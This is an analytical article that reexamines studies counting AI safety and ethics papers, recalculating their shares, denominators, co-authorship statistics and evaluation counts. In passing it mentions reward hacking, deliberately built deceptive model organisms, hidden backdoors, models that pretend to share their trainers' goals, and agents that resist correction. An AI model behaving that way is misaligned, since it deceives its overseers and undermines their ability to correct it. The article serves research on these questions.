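Strauss and colleagues began with OpenAlex, an open database of research, and extracted papers from these institutions that mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex contained nothing from Anthropic, so they also collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing Delaney's dataset. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they warn that this probably makes corporate research look less influential than it is. Other indexes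 have similar gaps. ETO's *Anthropic*, a profile in a database of companies' AI research, lists nine AI articles by the company from 2014 to 2024, fewer than the 12 interpretability papers that Delaney and Guest attribute to it in their first version alone.

The result was 9,439 papers, which they classified in three steps:

1. A program kept papers that contained at least one of about two dozen words, such as "safety", "bias", "trust", "evaluation" or "testing". This removed roughly half.
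2. A language model read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and decided whether it really was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178.
3. A language model put each of the 1,178 in one of eight categories and gave a reason for its choice.

The first step could discard sociotechnical work before any model processed it. A study of how nurses fit a chatbot into their rounds might use words like "workflow" and "adoption" but none of the required ones. The second and third steps would be hard to repeat, because the paper names three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places. It also gives no figure for how often human coders agreed with the labels.

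To calculate fractional authorship, the researchers gave each author a single affiliation, choosing one of the 11 tracked institutions where possible. The adjustment reduced the corporate total from 2,540 papers to 1,527 and the academic total from 6,899 to 3,578.

Google accounts for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, or 63%, while Anthropic and OpenAI contribute about 4% each. The corporate figures therefore mostly reflect Google's work. Strauss and colleagues combined papers from Google and DeepMind throughout, whereas Delaney and Guest left out Google's other main AI laboratory until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

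The citation counts are less reliable than the paper counts. The dataset lacks the final version of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's other papers had 17,709 citations combined, by the study's count.

### What the 4% is a share of

Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas, such as "clinician" for medicine, "phishing" for misinformation and "sycophancy" (excessive agreement with users) for behavioural risks. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 corporate papers and 217 academic ones, and reported these as 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers.

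Those are shares of all generative AI research, including work that has nothing to do with safety:

- Corporate: 67 / 1,527 = 4.4%
- Academic: 217 / 3,578 = 6.1%

These denominators, 1,527 papers for companies and 3,578 for universities, include the safety papers, though the study's summary of its dataset is confusingly labelled. The row "Safety & Reliability" lists 795 academic and 383 corporate papers, and the row "All Generative AI" lists 6,104 and 2,157. These four numbers add up to the dataset's total of 9,439, so the second row must contain only papers that are not about safety. The authorship-adjusted counts are labelled the same way, so the company total is 255 safety papers plus 1,272 others, and the university total is 438 plus 3,140.

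Before the authorship adjustment, 383 of 2,540 corporate papers, or 15%, were about safety. Taking the label literally would mean dividing 383 by 2,157, which gives an incorrect share of 18%. With the adjustment, the share is 255 of 1,527, or 16.7%, which the study reports as 16%. The academic figure is 12%.

The solutionism charge concerns safety research, so a critic needs the share of *safety* papers that deal with the high-risk areas. Most papers found by the keyword search are not safety papers. A paper about a program that summarises notes for clinicians, for example, would match the search without having anything to do with safety. Dividing the 67 corporate papers found by the search by the 255 corporate safety papers gives 26%, and the same method gives 50% for universities. Both results are therefore far too high.

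The study reports the percentage of papers in each area that were safety papers. Multiplying that percentage by the number of papers in the area gives an estimate of the number of safety papers from both groups together.

| Area | Papers, both groups | Share that are safety papers | Estimated safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 62 | 26% | 16 |
| Misinformation | 61 | 38% | 23 |
| Accuracy | 52 | 55% | 29 |
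| Finance | 45 | 18% | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 22 | 85% | 19 |
| Behavioural | 22 | 38% | 8 |
| Commercial | 21 | 28% | 6 |
| Copyright | 5 | 94% | 5 |
| **Total** | **290** | | **114** |

The stated safety shares, 12% of 3,578 papers and 16% of 1,527, give a denominator of about 674 safety papers, and 114 / 674 is 17%. With the study's own adjusted counts, the denominator is 693 (438 + 255) and the result is 16%.

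Some papers appear in more than one area. The areas add up to 290 papers, but the study's totals of 217 and 67 add up to 284, so the overlap is about six papers. Rounding may explain part of the difference. Even if all six were safety papers, removing the duplicates would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point.

About one in six safety papers touched on a high-risk area. That is roughly three times the 5.6% that the keyword search gives when both groups are combined and the total includes all generative AI papers.

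Separate estimates for companies and universities would be more useful than the pooled estimate but much less reliable, because the study gives only one safety percentage per area. If that percentage held equally for both groups, the share would be 12% for companies (32 of 255) and 19% for universities (82 of 438), but nothing in the study supports that assumption. The corporate share could be anywhere from about 2%, if universities wrote as many of the safety papers in each area as their totals allow, to about 26%, if companies did.

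Even the pooled 17% doesn't measure the share of sociotechnical work. A quarter of the estimated safety papers come from the accuracy area, which the researchers searched for with terms such as "hallucinations" and "coding errors". Engineers can reduce hallucinations without studying users. Excluding this area lowers the estimate to about 12%. "Reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it, also counts as a behavioural risk, although much research on it is done entirely in the laboratory.

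The search also misses relevant work. The language model sorted papers into eight categories, and two of them, "ethics and bias" and "policy and governance", probably contain many studies of people and institutions. Those studies count towards the 17% only if they use one of the search terms. The true sociotechnical share could therefore be higher or lower.

The researchers' own publicity exaggerated the finding further. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025) states that "only 4% of generative AI papers address real-world deployment impacts". The 4% figure applies only to corporate papers. The search also selected papers by subject, regardless of the stage of research, so it would include a laboratory test for hallucinations but might miss a field study of office workers.

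### Counts from 2026

Strauss and colleagues published a journal version of their study in 2026. It covers the same papers, so its data still end in March 2025. In the abstract, they now call the 1,178 papers "AI risk and reliability papers", which describes such a broad selection better.

The best recent count of company research is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, has experts grade nine AI companies. For one indicator, the institute counted publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse.

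| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **40** | **41** | **24** | **127** |

DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai had no safety papers in the count. Anthropic has overtaken Google DeepMind, whose output fell every year until 2025 but was on course to recover in 2026. The trends call for some caution because Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff then extended it. Stein-Perlman also warned in 2024 that counting papers is a crude measure, since it doesn't account for their quality and sometimes misses valuable work in other formats.

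Like Delaney and Guest's categories, this list can't show how much company research is sociotechnical, because the indicator covers only technical research on extreme risks. It also excludes papers on hallucinations, which belong to the area where Strauss and colleagues found the most corporate papers. But the Future of Life Institute publishes the full list, and 127 items are few enough for one person to code by hand. Doing so would at least show how much of the companies' technical research on extreme risks involves people.

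Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, asked the broader question of what fraction of all the companies' publications concerns safety. Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model classify each by its title alone. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic.

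The fall at Anthropic seems inconsistent with the institute's count, in which the company's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. They could both be true if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster. A commenter on Finke's LessWrong version gave a simpler explanation, that Finke's program had not visited the separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. The commenter named more than a dozen missing posts, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

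### Research that companies keep to themselves

All these counts omit research that companies never publish. Readers of Finke's post thought this made the question unanswerable with public data. They argued that companies publish very little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety research looks like a bigger part of their effort than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller compared with other companies' shares.

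That objection applies to any figure for safety as a share of company output, including the 16% from Strauss and colleagues, but not to the sociotechnical share of safety research, because capability papers are not in that denominator. The sociotechnical share can still be skewed if companies keep some kinds of safety research private more often than others.

Delaney and Guest give several reasons why some companies leave safety research unpublished. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful could help competitors. Other findings might help foreign governments, and sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. Secrecy also varies by subject. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, whereas a paper on robustness may teach attackers how to get around a defence. Robustness therefore probably makes up more of the companies' safety research than its 13% share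 of their papers.

To allow for unpublished work, the researchers asked how each kind of research would benefit each company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback scores well on usefulness because the training that makes a chatbot less offensive also makes it better at following instructions. Multi-agent safety scores poorly on reputation and regulation because nobody knows whom to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together. Delaney and Guest concluded that multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design would probably stay neglected unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded them.

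This is a sensible way to consider what the record leaves out, but it relies on judgement and produces no corrected percentages. It can also fail to predict what companies do. The researchers say companies have good reasons to avoid model organisms, since deliberately building a deceptive model could alarm the public, and a company that knows how its product might fail is easier to sue for negligence. Yet Anthropic pioneered the approach. In the first version of the study, the researchers also attributed 12 of the 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, and suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than its commercial incentives.

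Strauss and colleagues analysed incentives for the sociotechnical work that Delaney and Guest left out of scope, and they make a similar argument about liability. A company's logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation by its products, and companies do not want to publicise these problems while people are suing them. Liability therefore discourages the companies with the best data on real use from studying the resulting harm in public.

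Companies do publish some of this research. Anthropic published a tool called Clio that analyses conversations with its chatbot while protecting users' privacy, although Strauss and colleagues object that it leaves out business customers who build on the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has described a system that monitors its internal coding agents and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Companies presumably do much more of this research than they publish, since they need to know how their products behave.

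Unpublished research on robustness therefore makes the sociotechnical share look too high, while unpublished research on live products makes it look too low. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger, so a coder can only calculate the share under different assumptions about the missing work. This uncertainty matters less for one version of the solutionism charge, which is that the public and regulators know too little about how AI affects people. Research that stays inside a company doesn't inform them.

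Counting staff would avoid the problem of unpublished papers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A headcount would still need a coding rule to separate sociotechnical jobs from the rest, and companies don't release enough detail to apply one. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about their safety teams, OpenAI's entry listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. All eight sound technical, but the entry describes OpenAI's technical safety teams, so it could easily have left out employees who study users or institutions.

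## Counting safety papers across universities, conferences and forums

Companies write only part of the field's research. To cover the rest, researchers have searched journal databases, filtered the proceedings of large conferences and kept running lists of work posted on forums. None of them coded the papers they collected for sociotechnical content, so any share has to be estimated from numbers they published for other purposes. For one set of 6,442 conference papers, a rough proxy puts the sociotechnical share at 0%, 17.5% or 55.4%, depending on which papers the denominator includes.

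### A search of journal databases

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked whether published safety research is as preoccupied with existential risk as public debate suggests. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index peer-reviewed research from many disciplines. A paper's title, abstract or author keywords had to contain:

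1. a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning"
2. a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
3. a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "interact" or "delete"

The third condition can't have removed much, because its list includes "model", "system" and "data", and few abstracts about AI avoid all of those. The second condition mattered far more, and it favours papers about algorithms. Machine learning researchers commonly call a method "robust" if it still works when the data are noisy, so the word appears in many papers that never mention safety. A study of whether nurses trust a diagnostic tool, or of who is liable when the tool fails, could easily contain none of the three word stems. The search terms did not include "trust", "oversight", "accountability" or "incident".

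The search returned 2,666 papers. The researchers added 117 through snowball sampling, starting from 11 influential papers and looking for related ones the search had missed. They screened titles and abstracts, read the full texts of the remaining papers, and kept 383 of the original 2,783, or 14%.

They excluded a paper if it wasn't mainly about AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its contribution was too specific to one application to offer broader lessons. The last two rules work against sociotechnical research. Field studies are nearly always specific to one application. Korom and colleagues, for example, studied one alert tool in one chain of Nairobi clinics, so a strict reader would have rejected their paper. A new training algorithm tested on standard images passes easily because it isn't tied to a particular workplace.

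The researchers sorted the surviving papers into eight types of risk. In order of frequency, starting with the most common, they are:

| Rank | Type of risk | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on corrupted or mislabelled data |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model made a decision |
| 3 | System misspecification | Designers get the requirements or the type of model wrong |
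| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks safety limits while it learns by trial and error |
| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Someone tampers with a model's inputs or training data |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites itself or resists correction |

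The most common method was to design an algorithm and test it on data, followed by training agents in simulations and then by developing frameworks for analysing systems, such as benchmarks. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any test. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) estimates that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that only a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that safety researchers mostly worry about extinction, but weak evidence that they neglect institutions, because the search terms and exclusion rules had already removed much of the work that could have shown otherwise.

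None of the eight types corresponds to sociotechnical work. The closest is systemic safety, which the researchers describe as making sure a system is safe in the broader context of its deployment. They put it inside "lack of control enforcement", next to agents that tamper with their own reward signal. One of the two works they cite for it is a dataset for testing whether a model's moral judgements match people's, which a coder using the codebook above would probably class as technical. Other taxonomies make such work easier to find. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, so a count using those four areas would at least give a figure for systemic safety.

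When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grouped terms that tend to appear together in the abstracts, the largest group concerned people, health and society, and included trust and accountability. They interpret this group as reflecting the motivations behind the research. Anyone who measured the field by its vocabulary could therefore conclude that safety research is mostly about people, even though the researchers worked mostly on algorithms.

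A different search can produce the opposite bias. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review that Kasirzadeh also worked on, searched specifically for work on systemic risks. It started from 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers in depth and identified 13 categories of risk, including harm to democracy. Nearly every paper in that pool concerns AI's wider effects because the review selected papers on that basis.

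ETO, a project at Georgetown University that tracks research trends, uses a written definition instead of a search string to identify safety papers. Its staff labelled articles by hand and revised the definition several times. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to guess the labels, and kept the rules that were at least 74% precise. A classifier trained on those guesses now labels English-language AI articles.

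The definition covers research on making AI systems perform their tasks in real-world conditions with minimal side effects. It includes bias, user training, human-computer interaction and governance measures that affect how a system performs, so the Nairobi study would qualify. It excludes indirect effects on society, such as the possibility that AI will destabilise some governments. Public policy research is also less likely to qualify. ETO's pool should therefore contain plenty of research on users and much less on institutions.

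### Several labels per paper

The coding in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later comparison of safety and ethics papers is more useful for estimating a share. They drew up detailed lists of risks and mitigation strategies for each field. One of them then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels. The lists for the 1,780 safety papers contained 56 risks and 70 strategies.

The published tables show how often each label occurs. A paper can receive a label only once, so a label that occurs 29 times applies to at most 29 safety papers. Four of the safety labels seem the likeliest to contain sociotechnical work:

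| Label | Occurrences | Largest possible share of the 1,780 safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative systemic risks | 114 | 6.4% |
| Real-world deployment and testing | 60 | 3.4% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 2.8% |
| Requirements elicitation with stakeholders | 29 | 1.6% |
| **All four, if no paper has two of them** | **253** | **14.2%** |

The number of sociotechnical papers under these labels is probably lower, because some papers will have more than one of the labels and a real-world test may involve a robot arm and no people. But sociotechnical papers could also have other labels. "Risk assessments and audits" occurs 150 times, and an audit can examine a company's procedures as well as its model. Adding that label raises the upper estimate to 23%.

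The ethics label "participatory design" occurs 290 times, ten times as often as the nearest safety label, "eliciting requirements from stakeholders." The two labels differ slightly in meaning, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In this taxonomy, systemic risk now falls under "lack of monitoring", alongside hidden backdoors and models that pretend to share their trainers' goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate framing because they find it unclear what the term denotes in practice and how it differs from existing safety research. Their caution is understandable given the number of competing definitions, but it means that the biggest hand-labelled comparison of the two fields has no category for the work that critics say is missing.

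### A hundred thousand conference papers

Conferences are where most machine learning researchers publish, and their proceedings make a clearly bounded pool. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers and demonstrations. (The 2025 proceedings of two of the largest, ICML and NeurIPS, were not yet available.)

The first step was a keyword filter, which kept only papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords compiled from surveys of each field. The safety list ranges from specialist terms such as "reward hacking" to ordinary words such as "testing" and "honesty". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition", "copyright" and "human-in-the-loop".

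The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the title and abstract of each remaining paper to classify whether its main topic was safety or ethics.

| Conferences | Papers | After keywords | After language model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI and machine learning (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS) | 48,122 | 4,054 | 2,825 | 6% |
| Language processing (ACL and related) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4% |
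| AI ethics (AIES, FAccT) | 1,473 | 1,403 | 1,349 | 92% |
| Secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 86% |
| **Total** | **102,329** | **11,831** | **6,442** | **6%** |

(The keyword column adds up to 11,746, not the 11,831 that Roytburg and Miller give as its total. The other columns are consistent.)

The two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, supply 1.4% of the original papers but 21% of the final pool. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, so its papers have to come mostly from general conferences. Adding or dropping AIES and FAccT will therefore change the balance between ethics and safety considerably.

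The instructions to the language model define safety as the technical challenges of making advanced AI reliable, and ethics as AI's societal, moral and philosophical implications. They also exclude papers that merely apply AI in another domain. A study of how a hospital supervises its chatbot therefore counts as either ethics or irrelevant. These rules built part of the division that critics complain about into the pool before the papers were counted.

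For the final labels, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords. Each paper's score is

score = safety keyword matches / (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

An abstract with two safety matches, "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and one ethics match, "human autonomy", scores 2/3. Papers that score 1 are classed as "pure" safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. A single word can change a paper's group, as when a bias study becomes mixed because it mentions "testing".

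Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, and the papers they missed never reached the language model. Both rates are probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is hard to reconcile with the main run, where only 13% of NeurIPS papers passed the filter. The test may have counted a safety paper with an ethics keyword as a false positive, which could explain the discrepancy.

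The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. They agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5%. The study reports this figure as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, but it is the raw agreement rate, so the true kappa would be lower.

### Where the mixed authors went

The study's best-known result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between members of the same field. Roytburg and Miller linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the pool. They describe the result as over four in five collaborations taking place between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

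That description is puzzling, because 51% of authors in this network are mixed. The figures for each field also look odd, because both are lower than the overall figure. Of all links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%.

The numbers do fit together if the network has only two groups. Suppose there are 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author. For those 100 to be 26.5% of all links involving safety authors, there must be 277 links within safety. For them to be 31.8% of all links involving ethics authors, there must be 214 within ethics. The overall share is then

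(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The overall figure is higher because each cross-field link counts against both fields but appears only once in the total. The same calculation also reproduces the overall figures that Roytburg and Miller report after removing the best-connected authors, so the match is not a coincidence.

This arithmetic has only two groups, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted mixed authors. They can't have dropped them. By their definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. Two such people can never have written a paper together, so without mixed authors the result would have been 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have sorted each mixed author into the field that author leaned towards, or used some similar rule.

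The 83.1% is therefore best read as the share of co-author pairs in which both people lean toward the same field. Many of these people have published in both fields, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five collaborations are between pure specialists.

Some of the agreement is also automatic, because two people who write a paper together both get that paper's score. Imagine that every paper is safety or ethics at the toss of a coin, and that two authors have three papers each, one of them shared. If the shared paper is about safety, each author leans towards safety unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so each has a 3/4 chance of leaning that way. The chance that they lean the same way is

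(3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 62.5%

Nobody in this example prefers to work with their own field, yet the result is well above the 50% that unrelated labels would give.

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, versions of the network without any preference for one's own field. One shuffles the labels among the authors and keeps the links. The other redraws the links but keeps the number that each author has. The 83.1% was significantly higher than either model produced. However, both models also remove the automatic agreement between co-authors, so they can't show how much of the 83.1% that agreement explains. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's score.

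The null models cast doubt on another headline result, that contact between the two fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them. When the labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. Nearly all of that concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, whatever their subject.

The evidence on distance is more mixed. 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can, which suggests that ethics researchers are loosely connected even among themselves.

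AI safety and AI ethics are probably separate fields, because a method that ignores co-authorship also found little engagement between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full text of 3,536 papers and score how seriously each one engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4% as disengaged. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. The researchers checked every paper that the model had not initially classified as disengaged, but only 100 of the disengaged ones, so they could have missed some engagement.

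### Three shares from one set of papers

Changing the denominator can also change the sociotechnical share in the conference data. If a coder treats an ethics keyword as a rough sign of sociotechnical work, the 609 mixed papers and the 2,959 pure ethics papers count as sociotechnical, and the pure safety papers don't.

| Denominator | Papers with an ethics keyword | Papers in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
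| Pure safety papers | 0 | 2,874 | 0% |
| Pure safety and mixed papers | 609 | 3,483 | 17.5% |
| All safety and ethics papers | 3,568 | 6,442 | 55.4% |

The 0% is true by definition, since a paper with an ethics keyword can't be pure safety. The 17.5% is the most relevant to the solutionism charge, because it covers every paper that uses safety vocabulary and excludes pure ethics research. The 55.4% suits readers who think safety and ethics should count as one field. Without the two ethics conferences, it could fall to 44% if all their papers contain an ethics keyword.

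The proxy has serious faults, whichever denominator the coder chooses. Many ethics keywords refer to engineering. "Debiasing" and "fairness metrics", for example, can appear in a paper that involves no people, such as the image benchmark *Melange*. The safety list includes "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom", which are about the behaviour of companies and governments, so a paper on international competition could count as pure safety and add nothing to the numerator.

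Silva and Oduro's results suggest roughly how far the proxy overcounts. They found that about 10% of ethics papers and 1% of safety papers study people directly. If those rates held for Roytburg and Miller's papers, and the rate for mixed papers fell somewhere between, the share for the whole pool would be 5% to 6% instead of 55.4%. This test is narrower than the codebook's, since it would miss an analysis of a regulation, for example. Still, most of the difference between 6% and 55% must come from papers that use the vocabulary of ethics but study something else.

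Silva and Oduro's pool was almost the same size as Roytburg and Miller's and came from an overlapping period and type of source, but only 34% of its papers were about safety. In Roytburg and Miller's pool, 45% were purely about safety and another 9% were mixed. One reason for the difference is that Silva and Oduro did not count general reliability research as safety, whereas Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords included "AI robustness", "explainability" and "validation", which also matched a good deal of ordinary engineering.

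### Inventories on forums

A small team uses LessWrong to publish an annual inventory of technical safety research, which covers forum posts as well as papers. For the edition ending in November 2025, the team gathered more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700.

The team groups the links by research agenda, meaning a set of projects with similar methods or aims, and a paper can appear under several agendas. Unlike a database, the inventory can also include agendas that have gone quiet, criticisms of particular approaches, and estimates of how many people work on an agenda, such as more than 500 full-time staff on the everyday training methods that companies use to make models behave. The team calls the inventory shallow because its members aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

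The agendas contain about 770 entries, counting repeats, and roughly 200 are under interpretability. The descriptions of four agendas mention human institutions, communities or civic deliberation, and these four together contain 38 entries, or 5% of the total. Some of those 38 will be mathematical papers that don't study any real institution, and experiments with human participants may be listed under other agendas.

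That 5% can't be read as the sociotechnical share of the field, because the compilers deliberately left out misuse, policy, strategy, legislation, standards and society's resilience to AI. They wanted a guide to technical work on future systems, so the exclusions make sense. But the exclusions also remove most systems-level research from the pool, as Delaney and Guest's scope did for companies.

Readers also found mistakes that looked machine-generated. Someone from AE Studio, a company whose research has its own entry, reported that three of the outputs listed there had working links but titles that matched no real paper or post. The same entry listed a critique that didn't exist, with a placeholder as its web address. The compilers said they had written the text themselves and had disclosed how they used language models.

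A wrong title with a working link doesn't change the number of papers, but it could change how a coder classifies the paper, particularly if the coder works from titles alone, as Finke did with company research. An invented critique adds a nonexistent item to the count. Opening every link is tedious but feasible for 700 items, and would have caught both kinds of error.

Inventories like this one also affect academic counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their 35 laboratories and individual researchers from earlier surveys, including the inventory's 2024 edition, which was also limited to technical safety. A group that studies only how hospitals supervise AI would have had little chance of appearing in that edition and so of entering the academic pool through it.

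## Counting safety evaluations by how much context they test

Papers are awkward to code because a single paper can contain a theory, a training method and a user study. Evaluations are easier because each one has a target, so a coder can check whether the researchers measured a model's output, a person's behaviour or an effect on an institution. The coder can often tell from the method. Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They list benchmarks and adversarial attacks as methods for capability; behavioural experiments, user research and monitoring of real use for human interaction; and pilot studies, impact assessments and forecasts for systemic impact.

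The share also depends on whether we count papers or evaluations. Suppose a company publishes one report with nine benchmarks and one user study, and a university publishes one field study. If each paper gets a single label, the company's report is coded as technical, and 1 of 2 papers (50%) is sociotechnical. If any sociotechnical content qualifies a paper, both count (100%). If we count evaluations instead, 2 of 11 (18%) are sociotechnical.

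Counting evaluations gives each one the same weight, however much work it took. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that older language benchmarks could run on a laptop within a few hours. Running HELM, a large suite of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. A field trial in a clinic can take months of staff time.

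The word "systemic" is no more reliable as a sign of sociotechnical work in laws than in funders' programmes. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), but a developer might do so with capability tests alone.

### The 2023 review

In their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues also counted safety evaluations of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They included every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, provided that someone had published results from applying it to a generative system. Each evaluation had to be either a set of model inputs with a metric or the application of a method, such as a study of people using a system.

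That last condition removed some well-known sociotechnical work. The paper cites 2020 studies of a hospital and of police units as examples of testing AI in real use. Both studies concerned older predictive tools, so neither would have qualified.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability. The remaining 14.4%, which tested human interaction or systemic impact, is the sociotechnical share if a coder counts both layers.

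Sources disagree about how the 14.4% divides. One of them is a page by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

| Source | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and Isaac, 2023 | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| CREST | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025 | Under 6% | Under 10% |

The 2025 paper attributes its figures to a later, larger version of the review, but they fit the 2023 percentages in CREST's order. Weidinger and Isaac worked on both the website summary and the 2025 paper, so their involvement doesn't show which order is correct. DeepMind corrected the colours of the bars in the summary's chart about two weeks after publication. Somebody may have matched a bar to the wrong layer, though DeepMind didn't mention this in its correction note. Until someone recounts the underlying list, the systemic share for 2023 could be either 5.3% or 9.1%,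 and only the combined 14.4% is safe to quote.

The number of sociotechnical evaluations behind these percentages was small. If each evaluation counted once, the smallest pool that produces all three percentages is 132 evaluations, with 19 above the capability layer. A pool of 187 also fits, with 27 above that layer. Since the boundaries between layers are gradual, a different coder could easily have put a few evaluations in different layers. In a pool of 132, moving five into or out of the sociotechnical group would change its share by almost four percentage points.

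### The extended review

A sample of evaluations that a team already knows about depends on the team's contacts and interests. Largely the same group of DeepMind researchers therefore used a more systematic method in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining the names of risks and of major models with terms such as "audit", "social impact" and "human-computer interaction". They also read the documentation of the major models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form.

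The inclusion rule stayed much the same and covered work published from January 2018 to 15 December 2023. The team searched only for work in English. It found more than 200 evaluations and coded each by risk, method, type of output and layer.

Most evaluations still tested a model's output in isolation, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Those few made up a larger share of the evaluations for some risks, especially harm to people's autonomy and socioeconomic or environmental harm. But those risks had few evaluations of any kind, while 95 evaluations dealt with toxic output or the misrepresentation of social groups. The overall share of evaluations that examine interaction or systemic impact therefore depends partly on which risks researchers chose to test, and partly on how they tested them.

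Even the capability tests were narrow. Of the 95 evaluations, 23% measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders. Rauh and colleagues trace this practice to benchmarks that other researchers had built for the specific problem of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused these benchmarks as general tests of social bias, and the same approach spread to image models.

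Limited access explains some of the imbalance between layers. Outsiders can prompt a commercial model through a public interface but usually can't inspect its training data or filters. Many evaluations also came from announcements of new models, which the team searched deliberately. Those announcements concentrate on capabilities, so the pool was bound to include many capability tests. A search that started from hospitals, schools or employers might have found more studies of how people use models.

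Both reviews are now history. They cover the early period of public chatbots, and three years of newer models and evaluations are missing.

### What developers report and what outsiders test

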